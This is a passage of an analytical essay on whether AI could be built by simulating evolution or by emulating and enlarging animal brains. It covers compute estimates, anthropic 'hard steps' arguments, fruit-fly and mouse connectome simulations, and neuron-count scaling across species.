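Sempere objects that brains evolve in an environment, which already existed in nature but would have to be simulated on a computer. To train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a computer had to keep track of the board as well as run the network. To repeat evolution, it would have to simulate whatever the animals saw, ate and ran from as well as their brains.

He doesn't claim to know how much this adds. He estimates that the video game *Minecraft* needs about 500 billion FLOP/s. Running one copy for 10¹⁶ simulated seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹, but one copy could not hold 10²¹ worms. If every worm had its own copy, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

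A shared world would take much less computation. If the environment gets as much as Cotra allows for brains, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the total only doubles. Spread over the surface of the Earth, that gives each 10-metre square about 2 trillion FLOP/s, comparable to a graphics card. This is enough for fairly detailed physics at the scale of a dog, though not at the scale of a worm. A commenter on the forum copy of Sempere's post suggests that the search might not need a physical world at all, and that its candidates could instead play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. That would reduce the computation needed, but somebody would have to find games that select for general intelligence.

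At the other extreme, meanderingmoose estimates evolution's computation by counting atoms instead of brain activity. He argues that counting brain activity makes sense for a person's lifetime, because that activity is what makes the brain cleverer. But evolution improves DNA, and a heart attack or a drought affects which DNA survives just as much as a thought does. The post gives a total of 10⁷⁰ operations, but its inputs (10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of a million for everything else, one operation per atom per second and 10¹⁶ seconds) multiply to 10⁶⁰.

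He is right that selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings. But a simulation only needs to get the consequences for survival roughly right, which doesn't require following each atom. Shulman and Bostrom likewise doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would copy nature as closely as possible. They also consider giving the candidates robot bodies in the real world. This would avoid simulating physics, but the robots would have to live in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

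In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review from a 2023 mentorship programme, Ahuja and Schmidt collect these and other corrections. They point out that the critics confuse the computation evolution did with the computation people would need to get a similar result using modern methods. Counting atoms is relevant to the first amount, but an engineer would need only the second, which could be far smaller.

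### Measuring evolution in energy

The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, avoids the question of what counts as a computation by estimating energy instead. For an upper bound, he adds up everything that photosynthesis has captured since it began, about 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules. (An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and people used 539 of them in 2010.)

For a lower bound, he counts only the energy used by our direct ancestors' populations. For each of seven stages in their history, he estimates the population, the energy each individual used before reproducing, and the number of generations. For the last 6 million years he assumes 1,000 individuals at a time, each using 8,500 kilojoules a day for 15 years, over 400,000 generations. His table gives 186 exajoules for this stage, but the inputs multiply to 18.6. The other stages contain the same tenfold error,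 so the lower bound should be about 790 exajoules rather than the 8,000 he reports.

The two bounds are nearly ten orders of magnitude apart because nobody knows how much of the living world our ancestors needed. The lower bound leaves out the plants they ate and the insects that pollinated those plants. Winfield thinks the question can't be answered, because species keep reshaping one another's surroundings.

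Winfield also estimates the energy used by artificial evolution. Evolving a robot controller of about 100 artificial neurons, with a population of 100 over 1,000 generations, takes a PC about ten hours and 9,000 kilojoules. A candidate with as many connections as a human brain might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much energy to test. With the same population and number of generations, the total would be 0.09 to 9 exajoules, and the higher figure is less than 2% of the energy people used in 2010. Winfield expects the real requirement to be many orders of magnitude higher, because cleverer creatures take longer to test and would have to evolve alongside whole ecosystems. He concludes that the energy requirement is likely to be prohibitive. That conclusion depends on the need for ecosystems, though, and he has no figure for the energy they would require.

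Ahuja and Schmidt convert energy back into computation and get an upper bound for evolution of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the efficiency of the human brain, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using that of the whole body. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate. But they are hard to reconcile with Winfield's inputs. At his rate of 3,000 exajoules a year, photosynthesis captured about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules in 600 million years. That is enough energy for 9 × 10⁴³ FLOP at the efficiency of a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, about 1,500 times Ahuja and Schmidt's higher bound. So the energy available to life doesn't show that Cotra's figure is too high.

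### What an engineer could save

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural selection was inefficient at producing intelligence, from an engineer's point of view. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as immune systems that had to keep up with parasites. Selection often worked against intelligence because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In dangerous surroundings, animals died before they could benefit from what they had learned. Evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and it had no mechanism for detecting when a population was stuck on a local optimum.

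An engineer could select for reasoning directly, with a series of increasingly difficult tests, if anyone knew how to write them. The tests could be short, just as a few games are enough to judge a chess player, so a good fitness function might need only a tiny fraction of the computation required to simulate a life.

Shulman and Bostrom say that nobody knows whether the total saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of five orders would reduce Cotra's estimate to 10³⁶ FLOP, which fivefold annual growth would reach in about 13 years. Ten orders would reduce it to 10³¹, which would take about six years to reach, and 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶, which one modern graphics card can do in minutes. The grid worlds of Bejjani and colleagues probably used more computation than that and evolved nothing like general intelligence, so if savings that large are possible, nobody knows how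 to achieve them.

This uncertainty is much larger than the gap between Cotra's estimate and the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings in computation would be enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed. Language models are the best source of smarter variation so far, but a search that uses them doesn't repeat evolution from the start.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

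If only one Earth-like planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, faithfully re-running Earth's history would take about a million attempts on average to produce it. This would raise Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁴⁷. Ahuja and Schmidt credit the researcher Ege Erdil with a correction of up to this size.

Evolution could have needed a lot of luck to produce intelligence, even though it succeeded here. In a talk called *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman explains why by comparing intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar almost never evolved, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so finding it is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. But we would find intelligence on our planet however rare it was, because otherwise we would not be here to look.

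This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist. Shulman and Bostrom describe one possibility in which most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence, and another in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, every civilisation will see that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

Whether we can learn anything from our existence depends on how we should reason from it, which is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main positions with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, and you find that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

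Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your "reference class", the group you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. This result depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, your room number is no evidence about how the coin landed.

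Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails become equally likely.

Shulman gives another case that makes SIA look natural. A radio show tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should strongly suspect tails. Everyone agrees on this, but they disagree about whether existing is like being phoned. People in the directory exist whether or not they get a call, but there is no obvious list of possible people from which the actual ones are drawn.

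Betting gives one reason to accept SIA. Suppose everyone bets a dollar on tails, at even odds, before seeing their room number. Together they win a thousand dollars if the coin lands tails and lose ten if it lands heads.

### What the two assumptions imply about evolution

If the reference class is civilisations, SSA gives the result that the sonar comparison suggests. All civilisations evolved, whether intelligence is common or rare, so the fact that we evolved isn't evidence for either.

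SIA points very strongly in the other direction. Suppose intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ under one theory and on most planets under another. The second theory predicts about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so SIA favours it over the first by that factor. Even if other evidence favoured the first theory by a trillion trillion to one, the second would still be far more probable.

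SIA rules out intelligence being so rare that simulating its evolution would be hopeless, but it doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. SIA counts only observers whose observations match our own. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would arise as late in their planet's life as ours did, and spacefaring neighbours might have got here before us. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

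Many people will find this too easy, because SIA leads to a firm conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom do not settle the dispute over SIA, but turn to evidence that bears on how much luck evolution needed even without it.

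### Crows, octopuses and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved at least once, among our own ancestors. Cleverness that evolved separately in other animals is therefore evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, just as the separate evolution of sonar in bats and dolphins is evidence of how easily sonar evolves.

Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our lineage separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can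 pass the mirror test of self-recognition.

Once simple nervous systems existed, evolving a mind like a crow's was probably not very hard. If it had taken extraordinary luck, our ancestors would still have had that luck, since we are here, but crows and octopuses almost certainly wouldn't have.

The starting point may itself have been lucky. All these animals inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that made larger brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

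The evidence also doesn't cover human-level abilities, which no other living animal has reached. This might mean that the last steps to human intelligence are hard to evolve, or that humans have kept other species from taking them. We already occupy that niche, and we may have helped to drive our closest rivals, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be the only technological species on their planet, even where those last steps are easy.

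Shulman therefore leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm-like ancestor. There may be a hard step between crows or apes and humans. Or the ancestor may have had a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend. Observers would find such a brain in their own history however rare it was. The evidence from convergence is also weaker if the brains of crows and octopuses couldn't be scaled up, which remains an open question.

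### The hard-steps argument

The timing of our arrival is a different kind of evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for about another billion, so we appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through that period.

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that our late appearance on Earth suggests intelligence is rare. Biology doesn't tell us how long intelligence takes to evolve on average, and there is no reason for that time to match the lifetime of a planet, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared early. If it is much longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and those that do often produce it quite late in their lifetimes. We appeared late, so Carter concluded that the average time is much longer.

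Carter proposed that evolution had to get through one or more *hard steps*, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) defines as essential steps that were unlikely to happen in the time available. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks. Suppose many people each have an hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error, and you only hear about those who succeed. For those people, a lock that normally takes ten hours will have taken about the same time to open as one that normally takes a hundred hours, or even a million years.

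The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that get through all of them in the habitable period T, the fraction that finish by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ.

For us, t/T is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of civilisations would appear as early as we did. With seven, 21% would. The proportion falls to about 1% with twenty steps and one in five billion with a hundred. Hard steps also tend to be evenly spaced, with average gaps of T/(n + 1), including the gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period. The remaining billion years therefore suggest about four steps, and seven is roughly the most that fits well. Carter first allowed only one or two because he expected the Earth to remain habitable for another 5 billion years, but he later raised the number to five or six.

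If hard steps are separated by most of a billion years on average, two of them are very unlikely to have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. A long series of lucky accidents between apes and humans is therefore very unlikely, though this argument doesn't rule out a single one.

But a limit on the number of hard steps doesn't limit how hard each one was. A step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could leave the same record as a step with odds of one in ten. The timing can't reveal dead ends either. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but are usually of a kind that can't be scaled up and that prevents a better kind from taking over. Only the planets lucky enough to get a better kind would have observers, and the history of those planets would look ordinary.

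### The 2025 challenge

Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no particular reason why it would then have been greatly delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the Earth itself caused the delay. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in February 2025, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*.

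The main example is oxygen. The early atmosphere had almost none. Oxygen became a lasting part of the air by about 2.2 billion years ago, when 52% of the Earth's history had passed, and settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% had passed. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live permanently, and open fires need about 88%. On this account, humans could not have survived during most of the Earth's history, and they appeared fairly soon after it became possible.

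Mills and colleagues also reconsider the evidence for five steps often proposed as improbable: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace, or the first to take it may have filled the niche and prevented a second.

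The history of photosynthesis shows how evolution could repeat a step without our noticing. The ancestors of plants gained the ability to photosynthesise by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately done much the same thing within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about it.

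They say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two candidates, which came before there was much of it. Their alternative also requires that the environmental changes were likely. If planets rarely develop oxygen-rich atmospheres, evolution still needed luck, but in geology rather than biology. Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that a model with about three to nine hard steps still explains most of the facts, and that fewer are needed if delays took up part of the time.

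The hard-steps model predicts the even spacing of the five candidates, which are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, so Carter's explanation still has some support. But Mills and colleagues seem to be right that his argument from lateness is weak, because something other than improbable steps could plainly have caused the delay.

Delays also tighten the limit on hard steps. The last part of the route to humans may have been able to begin only when oxygen reached its modern level, 400 million years ago. If so, and if about 1.5 billion years were available for it, humans evolved in the first 27% of that period. If that part required one hard step, 27% of successful planets would be as fast. With two hard steps, 7% would be, and with three, 2%. So if these assumptions are right, the period in which mammals and birds evolved their large brains probably contained very few hard steps.

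### How much luck to allow for

Each view has a different implication for someone who wants to repeat the process on a computer:

| Assumption | How rare is evolved intelligence? | Extra computation to allow for luck |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | Not extremely rare | Perhaps some orders of magnitude |
| SSA, with Carter's explanation of our lateness | Rare, with up to about seven hard steps | No upper limit, if the search has to repeat a hard step |
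| SSA, with delays caused by the environment | The timing gives little reason to think it rare | Depends on how hard it seemed beforehand |

Evolution's luck matters to an engineer only if the search has to repeat the lucky step. If the origin of life or of complex cells was extremely improbable, that would explain an empty galaxy, but a programmer can skip both steps. The most worrying possibility for the evolutionary proposal is a hard step in the design of neurons or early nervous systems, because the evidence from crows and octopuses doesn't cover it. Today's language models make this somewhat less likely to be an obstacle, since they do a great deal of intellectual work with artificial units much simpler than real neurons. Machines may not need whatever was hard to evolve in the biological kind.

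## Building animal-style models

An animal-style model would avoid repeating evolution's search by starting from a brain that evolution has already produced. Its builders would have to decide how much of the animal to copy. They could copy its wiring neuron by neuron, copy its body and way of learning but use any artificial network that works, or try to match only its behavior.

Copying the brain in more detail takes more computation but requires less guesswork. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, expect a full simulation of the brain's physical workings to be many years away and very inefficient. But they warn that copying only the brain's general algorithms may leave out something crucial to safe and robust behaviour, because it is very hard to predict which details matter.

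### Copying a fly's wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. For the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, researchers spent a decade tracing neurons on printed images with felt-tip pens.

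*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of one adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Where the map overlaps with an earlier partial map of another fly, the strong connections largely agree, so one fly's wiring can mostly stand in for another's. But the wiring of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varies a good deal between individuals.

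Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working simulation. Each neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts. If it reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. Between spikes, two equations govern it:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 ms  and  dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here g is the neuron's input. Each incoming spike changes g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two neurons, up if the sending neuron excites others and down if it inhibits them. Under these equations, one spike raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts per synapse, so a neuron at rest fires only when spikes arrive through about 160 synapses at nearly the same moment. The researchers took all the other constants from earlier work and adjusted only the 0.275.

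They then switched on the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis). MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring.

Surprisingly, the simulation also predicted that a certain group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, though they wouldn't stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate the neurons in live flies, and both predictions held.

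Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions they tested were right, but that figure is high partly because the correct answer was "no" in most of the tests. In 106 tests, they activated one type of neuron and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis. Only 14 types had this effect, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the simulation. Its positive predictions are stronger evidence, since 10 of the 11 types it predicted would cause extension did so. In the other 58 tests, its accuracy was 84%.

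Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so switching on a neuron that only inhibits others has no effect. Shiu and colleagues think this explains one of their wrong predictions. The simulation also leaves out internal states such as hunger, direct electrical links between neurons, and neuropeptides (chemicals that can act far from the synapse). Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn.

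### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems connected this simulation to a virtual body and released a video of the fly walking, grooming and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The percentage appears to come from the 2024 study, which tested a brain simulation with no body, mostly by checking what individual types of neuron do. It doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

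Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more careful account. The program repeats this loop every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. Virtual sugar or dust touching the body activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain simulation calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals out of the brain, and translates their firing into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
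4. Controllers trained to imitate real flies carry out the commands, which changes what the fly senses.

Most of the movement therefore comes from the controllers. They are part of NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints from the Swiss technical university EPFL. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's signals into coordinated steps, and Eon simulates none of them. The company set by hand how strongly each signal affects the body, and says the activity in the fly's visual system is "somewhat 'decorative'".

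*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could have produced much the same video by having the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar point by connecting a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and this "digital sphinx" learned to walk.

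The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* also quotes Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, who says that any random network connected to the body in this way might make it walk. Eon had not published enough detail for him to tell whether its fly was more accurate than one driven by a random network. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

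Walking is poor evidence that a simulated brain is faithful, as the sphinx shows. The fly's wiring still mattered in the 2024 simulation, which nearly always stopped working when its connections were shuffled. Eon could test the complete virtual fly the same way, by shuffling its connections and measuring how much its behaviour changes.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. Andregg prefers to talk about levels of uploading. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in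 the brain emulation community* asks the field to agree on definitions and tests. This seems reasonable, since people can watch the same video and disagree about whether it shows an upload or a puppet.

Researchers have already filled one of the gaps. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps a fly's brain and nerve cord together, including the roughly 1,300 descending neurons that join them. It shows that motor neurons mostly take their input from sensors in the same part of the body, forming local loops that longer connections link. A faithful virtual fly would need those loops, which Eon's controllers currently replace. Janelia and Google have now made a male map too, which lets researchers compare the sexes. It has over 300 million connections, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*.

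### From a speck of cortex to a mouse

Mice are a better starting point for a general intelligence than flies, but nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain. The table shows how far mapping has got.

| Animal | Part mapped | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system | 300 | 10,000 |
| Fruit-fly larva | Whole brain | 3,000 | 500,000 |
| Adult fruit fly | Whole brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
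| Mouse | About a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Part of a total of over 200,000 cells | 500 million |

Maps of several larval zebrafish brains are also in progress. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have imaged the brains in enough detail to see synapses and have used software to trace the neurons, but were still correcting the results in 2025.

The mouse map comes from Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices. Five electron microscopes imaged the slices over about six months, producing two petabytes of images. People have corrected the tracing of only some of the neurons. Having activity and wiring from the same animal is rare, and it allowed the team to confirm across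 several visual areas that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other.

The recordings are also useful without the wiring. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network that learned from this mouse's responses to natural videos. The network can predict how visual neurons will respond to kinds of images it was not trained on, but it doesn't see, decide or move as a mouse does.

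One of the largest detailed simulations of a mouse's cortex has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses and runs on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* says it behaves like a real one. No complete wiring map exists to copy, so the simulation's builders took the cell types and connections from the Allen Institute's databases. The result is a plausible mouse cortex rather than a copy of any particular mouse's, and it doesn't include the rest of the brain. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, more modestly calls it a technical milestone that shows larger simulations are possible.

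A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a complete wiring map would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates $100 million and about five years. The lower estimate relies on three advances: a polymer that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can image it; proteins that give each neuron its own colour; and PATHFINDER, a Google program that proofreads the tracing.

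A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so the new estimate comes to about $1.40 per neuron. Recent zebrafish projects have spent about $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 for the worm. The cost would have to fall another seventyfold, in a brain whose neurons are larger and harder to trace. PATHFINDER processes 67,200 cubic microns an hour, so a single cubic millimetre would take about 1.7 years, and mapping a whole brain would require many copies running at once. The estimate may prove right, but it is a projection from methods that nobody has yet used together on a whole mouse brain.

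### Copying the body and the way of learning

A builder who doesn't need the exact wiring can start with the body and train a network to control it. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of this work, describes how researchers trained a virtual rat to imitate real ones. They tracked the whole-body movements of rats in an open space, then trained an artificial network to produce the joint forces that made a virtual rat follow the same movements in a physics simulation.

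The researchers then compared the network with recordings from real rats' brains. Its internal activity matched activity in the motor cortex and dorsal striatum, two regions involved in movement, better than the alternative models did. This supports the idea that these regions help compute the forces needed for a desired movement, a calculation known as inverse dynamics. The match is unusual evidence for an animal-style model because nobody had built the brain's wiring into the network.

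But the virtual rat has to be given the movement it should make. A real rat also decides whether to explore, eat or hide, and imitation training gives the virtual rat no reason to do so. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly with much the same strengths and limits. Its network learned to walk and fly by copying recordings of real flies, and it can use its eyes to steer.

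World-model agents are modelled even less on any particular animal. In a 2022 proposal, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that machines should learn how the world works mainly by watching it, as young animals seem to. His agent would contain a world model that predicts the result of each possible action. The model would predict a summary of the future and leave out details such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. A separate part would score the predicted outcomes, partly according to built-in drives, and the agent would choose the actions that score best.

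V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, is an early version of the world model. It learned by predicting missing parts of over a million hours of internet video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of a robot arm in a laboratory that was not in its training data. Given a picture of the goal, it predicted the results of various actions and chose those whose results were closest to the picture. It picked up objects and put them down, which is a real achievement but far less than a rat can do.

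Dreamer, another world-model agent, learned to predict how Minecraft would respond to its actions and practised inside those predictions. Its developers reported in a 2025 paper that it could find diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without learning from human players. Unlike V-JEPA 2, it got rewards for progress in a single game.

Both results support the general design, in which an agent learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to plan. But they provide little evidence about animals. A million hours of video would take more than a century to watch, which is far more experience than a rat needs.

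### Matching the behaviour

If it doesn't matter how the model works inside, its builders need a way to tell whether it behaves like the animal. In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed the "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to interact with the world as skilfully as a living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump through trees. They hoped that building such animals would give AI the basic skills that human intelligence depends on, since humans inherited most of their ability to perceive and move from much earlier animals.

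The proposal is more a goal for researchers than a finished test. It still needs a standard for how closely a model must match the animal, and the Eon video shows why a short demonstration isn't enough. A model fly that only has to walk, groom and eat can look convincing for a minute even if its brain contributes very little. A serious test would put the model in situations its builders didn't prepare it for and check whether it copes as the animal would.

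Animal-AI, first released in 2019, is a virtual environment that tests agents on problems taken from experiments on animals. Each agent is put in a small arena containing food, walls, ramps and see-through barriers. In a detour task, the agent has to move away from visible food to get round a barrier. In an object-permanence task, food rolls out of sight and the agent has to remember that the food still exists. Nearly all the tests reward finding food, so a creature with no language can take them.

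A 2022 study compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents that had entered the environment's first competition in 2019. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were much better at detours and object permanence. Both groups did badly at using tools. In 2024, researchers connected general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the environment, and the children still did better. Those models are several generations behind the ones of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what today's models could do.

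A high score would not make a system an animal-style model either, because a language model could reason its way round a barrier without having anything in common with a rat. The environment tests only for certain abilities that animals have. Advocates of the animal proposal want to scale up a whole animal, so they need the embodied Turing test, which tests whether a machine can do everything one animal does.

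### What is missing before there is anything to enlarge

Electron microscopes show where synapses are but not, directly, how strong they are. Shiu and colleagues estimated the strength of the connection between two neurons from the number of synapses between them, which worked well for some simple reflexes. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, caution that this number doesn't translate directly into functional strength. Researchers have had a complete map of the worm's wiring for about forty years, but the wiring alone still doesn't predict very well how activity spreads.

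Recording neural activity can help fill in the connection strengths, but researchers have recorded far too little. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Calcium imaging can follow almost the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, but it tracks a slower chemical signal and can't pick out every spike. In mice, it reaches about a million of the brain's 70 million neurons.

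More recordings alone wouldn't be enough. If two neurons always fire together just before a third, recordings can't show which one drives it. Researchers have to switch one off and see what happens. They can do this with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons, and some have proposed doing it systematically for the worm's entire nervous system.

A wiring map also does not reveal plasticity rules, which specify how experience strengthens or weakens synapses, because it shows only how the brain was connected when the animal died. A fixed copy may still be good enough for some uses, such as helping to explain how flies feed. But an enlarged brain would have additional neurons, whose connections could not be set from measurements of the original animal. Those connections would have to develop through growth and learning, so the builders would need the rules for both.

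Virtual bodies are more advanced, and detailed models of flies, rats and mice are already in use. Connecting them to a brain is harder. Eon had to guess how many spikes in a descending neuron should produce a turn of a given size. A more faithful version would need measurements of that relationship, as well as simulated muscles, hormones and senses that detect hunger or pain. The brain's reward circuits raise further problems.

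The animal then needs a simulated world to live in. A flat arena with a few pieces of virtual banana is enough for walking and feeding, but a beaver needs flowing water, mud and trees that fall when it gnaws them. An animal that learns would also need time to grow up there, and perhaps other animals to learn from.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, which is a small number for this much work. They recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies first. If a copy of a small brain fails when some detail is missing, researchers will know to measure that detail before anyone pays to copy a mouse brain.

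## Whether a larger animal brain would be generally intelligent

If researchers had a complete, working model of a mouse, enlarging its brain might produce a general intelligence. The main reason to think so is that evolution seems to have done something similar with primates.

### The human brain as a large primate brain

In 2005, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quick way to count the neurons in a brain. They ground up the preserved tissue in detergent until only the cells' nuclei were left, stirred the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread, and counted those in a small sample under a microscope. A stain that sticks to the nuclei of neurons showed what share of the cells were neurons. Approximate figures for five animals are:

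| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 70 million | 14 million |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The chimpanzee's total is an estimate from the size of its brain.

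Brain weight rises faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. Larger rodent brains have larger, more widely spaced neurons, so their weight rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.6. A mouse brain scaled up this way to 86 billion neurons, about the number in a human brain, would weigh about 36 kilograms. In primates, weight rises roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, so a macaque brain scaled up to the same number would weigh about 1.2 kilograms, fairly close to the weight of a human brain.

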